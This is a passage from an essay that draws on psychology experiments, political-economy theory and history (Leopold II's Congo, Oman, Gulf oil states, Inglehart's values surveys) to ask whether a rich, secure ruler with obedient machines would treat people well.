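Another participant in the 2026 discussion doubted that a comfortable ruler would ever try to become better. People often do the hard work of improving themselves because something in their lives feels wrong and they have run out of distractions, and a ruler with unlimited entertainment would never run out. The participant asked people to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and who faces difficulty or matures only if he asks to. He probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself, and it isn't obvious that an adult in the same position would.

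A long life does strengthen Herd's argument. Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in 10,000 that the ruler sincerely asks how to be a better person, and that asking once is enough. He then has about a 97% chance of asking within a century. But the reader objected that he might first have his own mind altered so that he never doubts himself, or order everyone to stop criticising him. If the chance of such a step is three in 10,000 a day, there is a 75% chance that he takes it before he asks how to be better, even if he lives for a million years.

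Herd replied that the ruler would not have to improve, as long as he cared about other people slightly more than he wanted them to suffer and told his machines to make life better for everyone. This repeats the argument from abundance, and it leaves open how much he would spend on them and whether he would notice beings he had never thought about. Herd himself lists the danger that a basically good person will make a huge moral mistake, such as failing to recognise that some beings can suffer, and never correct it.

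Another reader said that many people today are already almost completely safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control people's beliefs to keep their good opinion. Herd agreed that the worry would remain, but thought it much milder than the fear of being tortured after a coup, and he expected most rulers to win approval by giving people what they want. The experiments on incompetence and status suggest that he underestimates this danger, since their participants had nothing to fear but embarrassment, and that still made some of them unkind.

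### Who ends up in charge

Who gets power may matter more than how power changes them. Davidson expects that someone who seized the world for himself and a small group would probably have the traits psychologists call the dark triad, which are narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of remorse).

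His more hopeful point, that such a person would have less to gain from harming others once in charge, fits what Maner and Mead found. The leaders who sabotaged their groups were the ones who wanted to dominate, and they stopped when their position was safe. If people who seize power tend to want to dominate, security might calm them.

Complete security wouldn't calm everyone. Davidson mentions sadism and revenge, which are reasons to hurt people even when there is nothing to gain. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, found that some ordinary students with sadistic tendencies would do a boring task to earn the chance to blast an innocent person with noise. Most people who were willing to hurt the stranger would do it only if it took no effort. With limitless resources, a sadist could hurt people without having to work for the chance.

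Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that they are over-represented among the powerful. If 1% of people are like this and they are ten times as likely as others to end up in control, the chance that a given ruler is one of them is about 9%. If they are thirty times as likely, it is about 23%. With the same 1% share, the top of Herd's range for this chance assumes that they are at most about eleven times as likely as others to end up in control.

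Selfish, combative and manipulative people don't seem to have much of an advantage in ordinary careers. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and then looked at how much power they had at work about fourteen years later. Those with these traits had gained no more power than the others. Their aggression helped them, but they were also less generous to colleagues, which held them back. Herd similarly says that people often gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative.

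How powerful people behave depends much on how they got power. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated on a dice task were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where honest students were more drawn to public service. A government known for bribes attracts people who want bribes. By the same reasoning, a contest for control of the whole world that can be won by breaking the law would attract and reward very different people from those who rise through elections or inherit a share.

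The differences between people look larger and more reliable than the changes that power has produced in the laboratory. The forehead test and the golf results failed to replicate, while people in the same position, such as George Soros and Larry Page, can behave completely differently. That is a reason to care more about how controllers come to power than about what power will do to them, and to prefer many controllers to one. Herd says a small cooperative group would probably be safer than a single ruler, because one terrible person would have less chance of getting his way.

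### What no experiment can show

Nobody has ever held the kind of power that Herd describes. A volunteer in an experiment may control another student's pay for half an hour, but the experimenter still has more power than he does. The volunteer also knows that the experimenter is watching, that a committee has approved the rules, and that he may meet the other student afterwards.

Experimenters could make the power larger or let it last longer, and they could vary how secure it is, which few have done. An experiment that compared rich and poor leaders, each with either a secure or an insecure position, would directly test whether abundance and security work together. But nobody could run it for a century, and no experimenter can honestly promise a participant that he will never be ill, old or answerable to anyone. The effects that Herd expects and the decline that cousin_it fears would both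 take decades or longer to appear.

Experiments that randomly assign power to volunteers can show what it does to ordinary people. But the people who matter here may have schemed for twenty years to get power, and they may respond quite differently.

Experiments also produce averages, which are of little help if there will be only one ruler. If 95 out of 100 people grew kinder under complete security, the average would look excellent, but anyone ruled by one of the other five would have no way to replace him.

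## How have rich and secure rulers treated their people?

Some kings and dictators have ruled for decades with full treasuries and no serious rival, conditions that no experiment can reproduce. They are the closest historical examples of the secure ruler Herd imagines, although they all still needed soldiers to guard them and subjects to work for them. Their motives are hard to judge because a ruler may build hospitals for the patients' sake or for his own, so it helps to know first what a purely selfish ruler would do.

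### The bandit who stays

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed the people in his territory heavily in the 1920s. Most of them still seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he drove out. Olson's explanation was that a bandit who is passing through takes everything he can carry, but one who stays does better by taking only part of each harvest, because farmers who keep some of their crop will plant more next year. He also gains by keeping other thieves out and building things that make his subjects richer, because he can then collect more tax.

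Suppose a selfish ruler collects a third of all income in taxes. A road that costs $1 million and raises his subjects' income by $4 million brings him $1.33 million, so he builds it. If the road would raise their income by only $2 million, he would get back $667,000, so he doesn't build it, even though the country would be $1 million better off. Such a ruler provides some public goods, but far fewer than his subjects would choose.

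He also raises their taxes until a higher rate would discourage so much work that he would collect less. In Olson's example, the last dollar of tax shrinks the national income by $3, which costs the ruler $1 in other tax, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that earned a third of the national income would lose another $1 in earnings, so it would choose a lower rate.

In this theory, a secure ruler has more reason to leave his subjects' property alone. A mill worth $1,000 might yield $100 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing the mill, but one who expects to rule for 20 years, and whose subjects expect it too, does better to keep taxing it. Olson thought this gave subjects good reason to wish their king a long life, and explained why they often accepted his son as the next king, even if the son was ordinary.

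So Olson argues that security leads rulers to treat their people better out of self-interest. He compared the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle because he profits from them. Olson also observed that rulers want more than food and palaces. In his view, the greatest harm from autocracy came from rulers' appetite for military power, international prestige and more territory, which are largely positional goods.

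In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that secure rulers behave much like profit-seeking owners, since Stalin and Mao were "stationary bandits", meaning rulers who stay in place and tax the same people. Each ruled until he died and caused famines that killed millions of the people whose work he depended on.

### Whom a ruler has to please

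Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues start from a ruler's need for supporters. They call everyone with some chance of becoming an influential supporter the "selectorate" (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 2001). The people whose support the ruler needs to stay in office are the "winning coalition". This coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

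Suppose a ruler of 20 million people has $1 billion to spend. He could build clinics worth $200 to each citizen, or $4 billion in total. If he needs 10 million supporters, dividing the money among them would give each only $100, so they would prefer the clinics. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million, which they would prefer to the clinics. With these numbers, he switches from clinics to gifts when he needs fewer than 5 million supporters.

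The size of the selectorate, the pool of people who could join a ruler's coalition, affects how much he must pay his supporters. If 5 million people could in principle belong to the next ruler's coalition of 1,000, a general who backs a rival has perhaps one chance in 5,000 of a place in it. He will stay loyal for much less than an equal share of the budget, and the ruler can keep the rest. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, adds that autocrats who survive their first two years become less likely than democratic leaders to lose office. Other political scientists doubt that the size of the coalition explains much beyond what the difference between democracy and dictatorship already explains.

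A dictator in this position is fairly safe and has a lot of money he doesn't need to stay in power. In the theory, he is free to spend it on his people. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as rulers who wanted to improve their countries. He thinks Mao and Fidel Castro also sincerely wanted to help the poor but had ruinous ideas about how to do it. Most autocrats, he says, seem simply to loot, like Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire. This is one scholar's impression rather than a count, but it concerns the rulers most relevant here, those with the money and security to be generous.

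### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State in central Africa, which belonged to him personally and not to Belgium. Because the same man ruled both at once, Bueno de Mesquita treats the two countries as close to a natural experiment.

In Belgium, Leopold twice dismissed cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he had to work with an elected parliament. During his reign Belgian workers gained the right to strike, the government built roads and railways to reduce unemployment, and an 1889 law that he supported banned the employment of children under 12. Industry and trade grew quickly.

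In the Congo, Leopold needed the support only of the armed men who worked for him. His agents forced villagers to collect ivory and, later, wild rubber, and set a quota for each district. Soldiers in his private army, the Force Publique, earned low wages plus commissions that depended on how much wealth they delivered. They beat, maimed and killed people who fell short. They had to bring in severed right hands to prove how many "rebels" they had killed, and because officers rewarded them for hands, they also cut hands from living people, including children. Leopold built roads only where they carried rubber to market, and he never visited the country. He gave it up to the Belgian state in 1908, after campaigners had made the atrocities impossible to deny.

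Nobody knows how many people died, because there was no reliable census. Estimates of the fall in population run from 1.2 million to 10 million. Roger Casement, the British consul who investigated the territory, thought in 1904 that as many as three million had died. The highest figure is associated with the writer Adam Hochschild, who concluded that the population had fallen by about half between 1885 and 1920. His total covers hunger, exhaustion, disease and missing births as well as murder, and includes 12 years after Leopold lost control. Bueno de Mesquita is therefore careless to write that as many as ten million "may have been killed".

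The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson worked backwards from 1950s data on age and sex to estimate the population in 1885, a method that depends heavily on assumptions about the years in between. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the population decline up to 1940 mainly to diseases that caused infertility, whereas earlier writers blamed deaths from exploitation and imported illness. These disputes over numbers and causes do not cast doubt on the forced labour or the mutilations.

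The Belgian half of Bueno de Mesquita's comparison is weaker than he suggests. He credits Leopold with compulsory primary education, which Belgium adopted only in 1914, after the king's death. At the start of the reign only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, so most of the workers who benefited from the reforms had no vote. Many of them rioted in 1886, three years before the law on child labour. In 1893, during a general strike, Belgium gave all adult men the vote, though some got more votes than others. The workers' ability to riot and strike may explain these reforms better than Leopold's need for their votes.

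The two populations differed in more than their institutions. The Belgians were Leopold's own people, and the Congolese were Africans he never met. Bueno de Mesquita argues that racism isn't needed to explain the difference in how Leopold treated them, because Mobutu, who was Congolese, later ran the same country for his own profit with a similarly small circle of supporters. That is a good reason to think incentives explain the looting. But by Bueno de Mesquita's own account, Mobutu was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions. Contempt for strangers may explain part of that gap.

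Leopold didn't relent in the Congo once he grew rich. The colony had nearly ruined him financially in its early years, which gave him a motive to exploit it then, but the worst of the rubber terror came after it had become profitable. He was generous to Belgium, where he spent much of the money from Congolese forced labour on parks, monuments and grand buildings. In 1900 he offered most of his Belgian estates to the nation, partly to stop his daughters from dividing them up after his death, and Belgians still enjoy some of the parks.

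### What oil money did

Oil gives a ruler large revenues that depend very little on his subjects. He needs a few thousand workers, some of them foreign, and someone to buy the oil. If abundance makes rulers generous, the rulers of oil states should be generous.

The political scientist Michael Ross argued in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil helps autocrats stay in power. They can keep taxes low, buy people off and pay for large security forces, and their economies can grow without creating the educated workforce that tends to demand a say in government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Perhaps many oil states would have been autocracies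 even without oil.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. They found that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic after that. Their argument seems stronger to me, because a ruler can't use profits that go to foreign shareholders, and a history that starts in 1800 mostly covers years when foreign companies kept most of the profits or nobody had drilled for oil yet.

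A country can be undemocratic and still treat its people well, so the effect of oil wealth on living standards is a separate question. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) studies Brazilian municipalities that received money because oil companies were drilling nearby, often offshore. The windfalls had little to do with anything the towns had done. Town halls with more oil money reported spending much more on housing, schools, health and transport. But household surveys and official records showed that services and incomes had improved much less than this spending should have allowed, and in some respects not at all. Some of the money had apparently gone missing. The mayors were elected, so elections did not guarantee that residents benefited from a windfall.

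Researchers disagree about whether oil states generally neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, note that most studies link oil and minerals to lower spending on health and education and worse results in both. But many of those studies compare oil states with equally rich countries that have no oil, which is misleading because oil raises a country's measured income long before the money builds schools. Studies that avoid this mistake tend to find that oil and minerals improve people's lives. Averages can also hide large differences between rulers.

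Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas revenues, a little over $8,000 per person each year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been under its own autocrat since the 1970s, and both were desperately poor when these rulers took over. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 children died young in 1971, and 9 did in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the money went to the president's small circle, including his son, a government minister who bought a $30 million house in Malibu.

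### Why Oman's sultan built schools

Oman's oil revenue began in the 1960s under Sultan Said, whom British officials described as a miser. He allocated 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He also had a political reason to spend little on education, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

By 1970, left-wing rebels in Oman's southern region of Dhofar seemed to be winning their war to overthrow the sultan. Their main complaint was that the country stayed poor while its oil revenue grew. When a second group began attacking towns elsewhere in Oman, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Within days Qaboos had ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Army spending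 also rose. The government treated rebels who changed sides generously, and by 1976 it had won.

Eibl and Hertog think the threat explains the change. Using data from 1950 onwards, they compared countries whose governments faced a serious organised movement to overthrow them with similar countries that did not. In oil-rich states where a movement wanted to take over the central government, access to health care and schooling became better and more equal over the next 15 years. Secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Oil-rich states facing separatists showed no consistent improvement, presumably because people who want their own country are hard to win over with public services. Poorer states facing revolution showed no consistent improvement either, because they had a motive to spend but lacked the money.

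Some of the best evidence suggests that wealth made generosity possible, but rich rulers with nothing to fear from their people generally kept the money for themselves. The finding that enrolment rose under threat of rebellion comes from nine oil states, and the effect appeared only where the rebels were left-wing. Rebellions also don't occur at random. Repression increased after these threats too, so people who got clinics often got more police.

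Insecure leaders behaved worse in laboratory experiments, but they feared a single talented rival, whom they could push aside. A whole population is harder to push aside, so a ruler may find it easier to please the people instead. He does this for his own sake rather than out of generosity, but his spending can still save many children's lives.

### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Eibl and Hertog find that other Arab oil monarchies also expanded welfare quickly when revolutionary movements threatened them after the Second World War. Gulf citizens now have some of the most generous benefits in the world. Qatar gives its citizens free schooling, health care, and household water and electricity, and helps them with land and housing. About four in five working Kuwaitis have a government job.

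Rulers still spend more on their people when they feel threatened. When revolutions spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay, and Kuwait's ruler gave every citizen about $3,600 and free basic food for more than a year. Fear may not fully explain such spending, though. Qatar saw almost no protest that year, yet its government raised most public salaries by 60%. It may have been trying to prevent unrest, or it may have been sharing money that it had no better use for.

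Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small share can trigger it. If they are right, a ruler who fears conflict may be safer sharing a lot or nothing than sharing a little.

Most people who live in the smaller Gulf states are not citizens. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and about seven in ten in Kuwait. Saudi Arabia's 2022 census counted 13.4 million foreigners in a population of 32.2 million. Many come from South Asia and Africa to build, clean, drive and care for children. Under the kafala sponsorship system, workers' right to stay in the country has traditionally depended on one employer, who could often stop them from changing jobs or going home.

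Qatar made little effort to find out why migrant workers died there before the 2022 football World Cup. The Guardian reported in 2021 that more than 6,500 workers from five South Asian countries had died in Qatar since it won the right to host the tournament. That figure includes deaths from all causes among a very large population, so many were unrelated to work. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, counted 50 deaths at work and about 500 severe injuries in 2020. Qatari authorities often recorded the deaths of young men as natural without establishing the cause, so the number killed by heat is unknown.

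Qatar let workers change jobs without their employer's permission in 2020, and in 2021 introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing. It made these changes under intense foreign criticism before the 2022 World Cup. The workers had little power to demand them, because the government could deport anyone who organised a strike.

For decades, Gulf rulers have been rich enough to give every foreign worker decent housing and medical care for a small fraction of what they spend on citizens. The workers go without because they are outsiders who can't threaten the rulers, which is a reason to worry that future controllers would neglect beings with no power of their own. Most citizens, though secure themselves, haven't demanded better treatment for the migrants who clean their houses.

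### Concessions and what they cost

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites in Britain and elsewhere widened the vote in the nineteenth century to avoid being overthrown. In their theory, a rich elite facing revolt can promise to tax itself and help the poor, but the poor know it will have no reason to keep that promise once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote is more convincing, because they can then set the taxes themselves in calm years.

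Their theory implies that rulers will share power where revolt is possible but rare. Where unrest is frequent, the elite will have to keep paying the poor anyway, so the poor can trust it to do so even without the vote.

After losing the Crimean War, Tsar Alexander II of Russia told his nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. He freed the serfs in 1861, and in 1864 his government created local assemblies, called zemstvos, with seats for nobles, townspeople and peasants. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) found that peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often in the preceding years.

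The government did not give peasants a voice in the places where it had the most to fear. This is what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts, but the assemblies' later spending didn't follow the pattern that the model requires, so the reason may be different. Perhaps officials just didn't want to give power to people who had recently rioted.

Autocrats have also given away land, and in Latin America they have done so more often than democracies. Michael Albertus argues in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) that they do it when they have fallen out with the big landowners and no parliament can block them. The officers who took power in Peru in 1968 broke up great estates, and by 1980 the state had redistributed nearly half of the country's privately owned farmland. The peasants gained, but the land came from the government's rivals, and taking it ruined people who might have challenged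 the government. A ruler with no rivals would not have this reason to give land away.

Pensions can also help rulers stay in power. Otto von Bismarck's Germany introduced the first national old-age pension in 1889, while socialist organisations were banned. Carl Henrik Knutsen and Magnus Rasmussen, in *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2018), found that dictatorships with large pension schemes were less likely to collapse. A pension gives recipients a reason to want the regime to last for decades. It is also hard to withdraw, since cutting it would give opponents a cause to unite around.

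This may be why Oman kept building clinics long after its rebels had lost. Qaboos ruled until 2020, more than 40 years after the war ended, and he never went back to his father's way of governing. His record would look the same whether he acted from habit, fear of another revolt or real concern for Omanis.

### Autocracies that did well

Some autocracies have raised living standards faster than most democracies. Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu's *Making Autocracy Work* (2007) identifies the periods of autocratic rule with the best results on objective measures. It concludes that in these cases a ruling group, such as a party or an army, could replace a leader who did badly without losing its own power. Leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. When a leader in a successful autocracy died of natural causes, the group could usually choose another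 and stay in power.

So these regimes were secure even though their leaders could not count on keeping power. This counts somewhat against the idea that a leader whom nobody can remove will become good. It better supports the view that a small group of controllers would be safer than a single one, provided the group can dismiss its own leader.

Outside threats probably helped too. South Korea's generals built up industry partly because they faced a hostile North Korea, and the country's growth helped create the middle class that ended military rule. Lee and Deng, Bueno de Mesquita's examples of public-spirited autocrats, both governed countries that felt vulnerable. None of these cases shows how such a leader would act once he had nothing to fear.

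### Rulers who need nobody

Defenders of the argument from abundance can fairly say that no ruler has yet been rich and secure enough to test it. Every ruler could fall ill, lose a war or face a coup, and all needed other people's work. Leopold's soldiers cut off hands because he wanted rubber and only people could collect it. Sultan Said kept Omanis ignorant because he thought educated people would rebel. A ruler with obedient machines would have no use for forced labour, and he could open a school in every village without risk to himself.

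In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect abundance to make rulers less generous. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their power. Once machines can do all the work, they expect governments to get their revenue from taxing the companies that own the machines, much as Saudi Arabia gets most of its revenue from oil. Schools and pensions would then no longer bring any return. Oil's owners have some reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but artificial intelligence does not run out.

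*The Intelligence Curse* argues that fear of revolt would not protect people, and gives three objections to relying on it. Rulers who had bought people off would still have no incentive to care about them. They could return to repression later. A government with machines to watch everyone and cheap armed drones could find and crush nearly any uprising before it became dangerous. Oman's record is some evidence against the second objection, but Qaboos still needed Omani soldiers and officials to run the country, whereas a ruler with machines would not.

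Both sides are partly right, and the older theories explain why. In Olson's model, a ruler builds a road if his share of the extra income covers its cost. If his subjects earn him nothing, he has no reason to build roads that only they use, or to rob them. In the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a ruler guarded by machines needs no coalition, so he can spend his whole budget as he likes. Under both theories, how he treats his subjects then depends only on what he wants for its own sake.

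Drago and Laine assume that rulers' generosity would amount to little, because they think powerful organisations don't act out of kindness. As Ruth's example shows, the optimists need to assume only a little kindness, provided the ruler doesn't want the resources for something else. That condition is hard to meet. Where European settlers in North America and Australia wanted land but had little use for the labour of the people living on it, they drove them off. A ruler who could reach a million galaxies would have little need for the land people live on, unless his wants were like Victor's.

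The record of rulers with money to spare doesn't justify confidence that wealth makes rulers generous, or that it doesn't. Said of Oman had new oil wealth but spent 0.8% of his budget on schools. His son transformed the country within a year of replacing him, so their subjects' lives depended on which of them ruled. Lee in Singapore and Mobutu in Zaire both had wide freedom to choose how they governed, and they chose very differently.

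Drago and Laine therefore place their hope in institutions that exist before the money arrives. Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969, when it had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years, with honest officials and a free press. It saved much of the proceeds in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per resident, and limits how much of it each government can spend. Norwegians are about as rich and secure as any population has ever been. They give roughly 1% of their national income in foreign aid, one of the highest shares in the world, to people who can neither vote in Norway nor threaten it, but they are keeping the fund itself for future generations of Norwegians.

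## Do people in secure societies become more tolerant and impartial?

Norwegians may give generously to foreigners partly because they grew up safe. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart spent five decades testing a related idea, that people who can take survival for granted come to care about different things from people who can't. If he was right, security could make people kinder by changing what they want, a possibility that the formulas for Ruth, Tom and Victor leave out.

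### Scarcity and youth

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart argued that people attend most to whichever important need they haven't yet met, as a man lost in a desert thinks of little but water. He later called this the scarcity hypothesis, and in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007) he compared it to diminishing marginal utility. Under this hypothesis, hungry or frightened people put food and safety first, while people with plenty of both turn to belonging, self-expression and a say in decisions.

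His socialization hypothesis is that people form their basic values before adulthood, in response to the conditions around them, and change them little afterwards. Together the two hypotheses predict that a society's values change slowly. If a country becomes prosperous in 1950, its values will change little until the children of the boom reach voting age, and will then keep changing for decades as older people die.

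If only the scarcity hypothesis is true, a man who makes a fortune at fifty should soon lose interest in money. If the socialization hypothesis is also true, he will mostly keep the priorities he formed as an anxious boy.

### Measuring the change

Interviewers ask people to pick their country's most important goal for the next ten or fifteen years, and then the second most important. According to GESIS's *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)*, the standard list has four goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. Inglehart calls people who pick the first two materialists, people who pick the last two postmaterialists, and everyone else mixed. A longer version has twelve goals. Inglehart made people choose because nearly everybody approves of all the goals when asked about each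 separately.

In a 1970 survey of six western European countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among those aged 18 to 25, there were more postmaterialists than materialists.

Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel followed each generation in the same six countries until 2000 to see whether the young became more materialist as they aged. Every generation became more materialist when inflation rose, but the effect wore off, and after thirty years none was more materialist than at the start. The countries became less materialist as the young replaced the old. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by 24 percentage points in the United States and 34 in West Germany. By about 2000, postmaterialists outnumbered materialists in all nine Western countries with early surveys, and by 2.5 to 1 in the United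 States.

### From postmaterialism to tolerance

Inglehart's question is about goals for one's own country, so it can't show how people feel about outsiders. He and others therefore used the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, family, politics and trust in around a hundred countries since 1981. They found that answers to many of its questions are correlated. Countries with many postmaterialists also have more people who accept foreigners and gay people as neighbours, support equality for women and think that most people can be trusted. Inglehart called this end of the range "self-expression values" and the opposite end "survival values". Rejecting foreigners, gay people and people with AIDS as neighbours correlates at 0.81 with survival values.

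Pippa Norris and Inglehart extended the theory to religion in *Sacred and Secular* (2004). They argued that people who grow up exposed to hunger, disease or violence turn to religion for reassurance, and that religious practice declines as existential security spreads. Welzel developed a related measure, emancipative values, which combines support for children's independence, equality for women, free choice in matters such as divorce and abortion, and a public voice in government. He argued that wealth and security lead people to want these freedoms, and that this leads them to press for democracy.

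Values differ most between generations in countries where living conditions have changed most. In rich countries, young people hold self-expression values much more strongly than old people do. Inglehart reports that young and old gave much the same answers in poor countries whose economies had grown little in fifty years.

He also insisted that people's values depend on whether they feel secure, which depends on public services as well as income. He therefore didn't expect many postmaterialists in Kuwait, where he thought income was too unequal and government too ineffective for many people to grow up feeling safe. This is plausible, but Kuwaiti citizens have had free services and government jobs for decades. If a rich country with traditional values can always count as insecure, the theory becomes hard to refute.

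### Doubts about the index and the cause

An index of values should identify people with a consistent outlook. *Postmaterialism in world societies* reports a test that split the index's twelve goals into three sets of four, using surveys from 42 countries in 1990–93. The three scores were almost unrelated, and in three-quarters of the countries the answers failed minimum standards for measuring a single dimension. Where prices or crime were a problem, people gave those goals priority, so the answers may largely reflect current worries. Inglehart argued in the index's defence that postmaterialism predicts many other attitudes, which random answers would not do.

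The standard list includes rising prices but not unemployment. Harold Clarke and several colleagues argued that in a slump with low inflation, people worried about losing their jobs may choose "more say in government" because nothing on the list addresses their concern. When the researchers replaced the item on prices with one on jobs in an experiment, the numbers of materialists and postmaterialists changed markedly. *A Refined Inglehart Index of Materialism and Postmaterialism* corrects national scores for inflation and violent crime. Both affect the scores, but a trend towards postmaterialism remains after the correction, and economic growth alone can't explain it.

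Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, disputed the socialization hypothesis. In European surveys, they found that economic security in people's formative years had no significant effect on their later answers, but the state of the economy at the time of the interview did. They also found that young people scored higher on postmaterialism because they had more education. Inglehart's thirty-year record doesn't settle this dispute, because schooling, like the memory of a safe childhood, stays with people for life. But rich and secure countries also educate more of their children, so security may affect values partly through education.

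Values might also change before wealth does. In *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* (2018), Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson reconstructed a century of values by treating each generation's survey answers as a record of the period when it grew up. They found that a decline in religion usually came before economic growth, and that tolerance for individual rights predicted later growth even better. Their method assumes that people's values stay fixed after youth, which Duch and Taylor questioned. Even so, the study shows that the correlation between wealth and tolerance can't establish which causes the other.

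### Recessions and imports

Recessions are a better test because nobody chooses when to be born. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo, in *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014), compared Americans who had lived through a regional recession between the ages of 18 and 25 with those who had not. The first group was more likely to think that success depends on luck and wanted the government to do more for the poor. Maria Cotofan, Lea Cassar, Robert Dur and Stephan Meier found that hard times at that age also made people care more about pay and less about meaningful work for the rest of their lives, as Inglehart would have predicted.

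Cotofan, Dur and Meier also found that the extra sympathy for the poor did not extend to immigrants. People who came of age in bad economic times were more opposed to immigration throughout their lives. If these results hold, hardship in youth makes people more generous towards the poor of their own country and less open to outsiders, so a secure upbringing could make people more impartial but less generous.

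Losing security as an adult matters too. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western European regions whose industries faced more competition from Chinese imports shifted more towards nationalist parties. Because these regions might already have been in decline, they estimated the effect using the growth of Chinese exports to the United States, which local conditions in Europe could hardly have caused.

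All these studies compare people who had a secure job or a good start in life with others who didn't, so they can't show whether security beyond a comfortable life makes any further difference.

### The world's values are diverging

Countries moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread of national averages grew most, by 141%, on whether homosexuality can be justified. It also grew a lot on euthanasia, divorce, abortion and whether children should learn obedience. This is the opposite of what we would expect if wealth and security made people everywhere more tolerant, because countries should then become more alike as poor ones grow richer.

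Most of this happened because rich Western countries became more tolerant while average answers in Asia and Africa barely changed. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

Income explains part of the pattern. Rich countries' values resemble one another, and wealth predicts how far a country's values lie from the world's midpoint, though the relationship is modest (0.18, where 0 would mean none). This relationship holds in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Hong Kong and Canada both doubled their income per head between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

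Countries with similar religions hold similar values, even after allowing for wealth and distance. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike. Some rich Middle Eastern countries became more religious as they grew wealthier, perhaps because faith helps distinguish them from their former rulers. These findings suggest that security gives people more freedom to live by their values, and that local history strongly affects which values those are.

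Tolerance has also met resistance in the countries where it spread furthest. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, which sets out plans for a new round of interviews, mentions the rise in several European countries of populist governments and movements that work against fundamental rights. Inglehart and Norris argued in 2017 that such movements had more support than thirty years earlier because many people's jobs and incomes had become less secure. They also thought that older and more traditional people were reacting against the change in values itself. If security lets young people abandon traditions that others still cherish, it can cause a backlash even if no one becomes poorer.

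The next results will show whether the backlash has changed the underlying values. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, the eighth wave of interviews began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026. King's College London expects new British results early in 2027.

### Tolerance is cheaper than impartiality

Tolerance mostly requires people to leave others alone, while impartiality may require them to give up a great deal for strangers. Someone can accept a neighbour's same-sex marriage and still never give money to anyone outside their family. The difference appears in Inglehart's own list, where agreement that the government should ensure that everyone is provided for correlates at 0.69 with survival values. People in the most tolerant countries are less likely to agree, perhaps because they expect others to look after themselves or because they already have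 a welfare state that provides this support.

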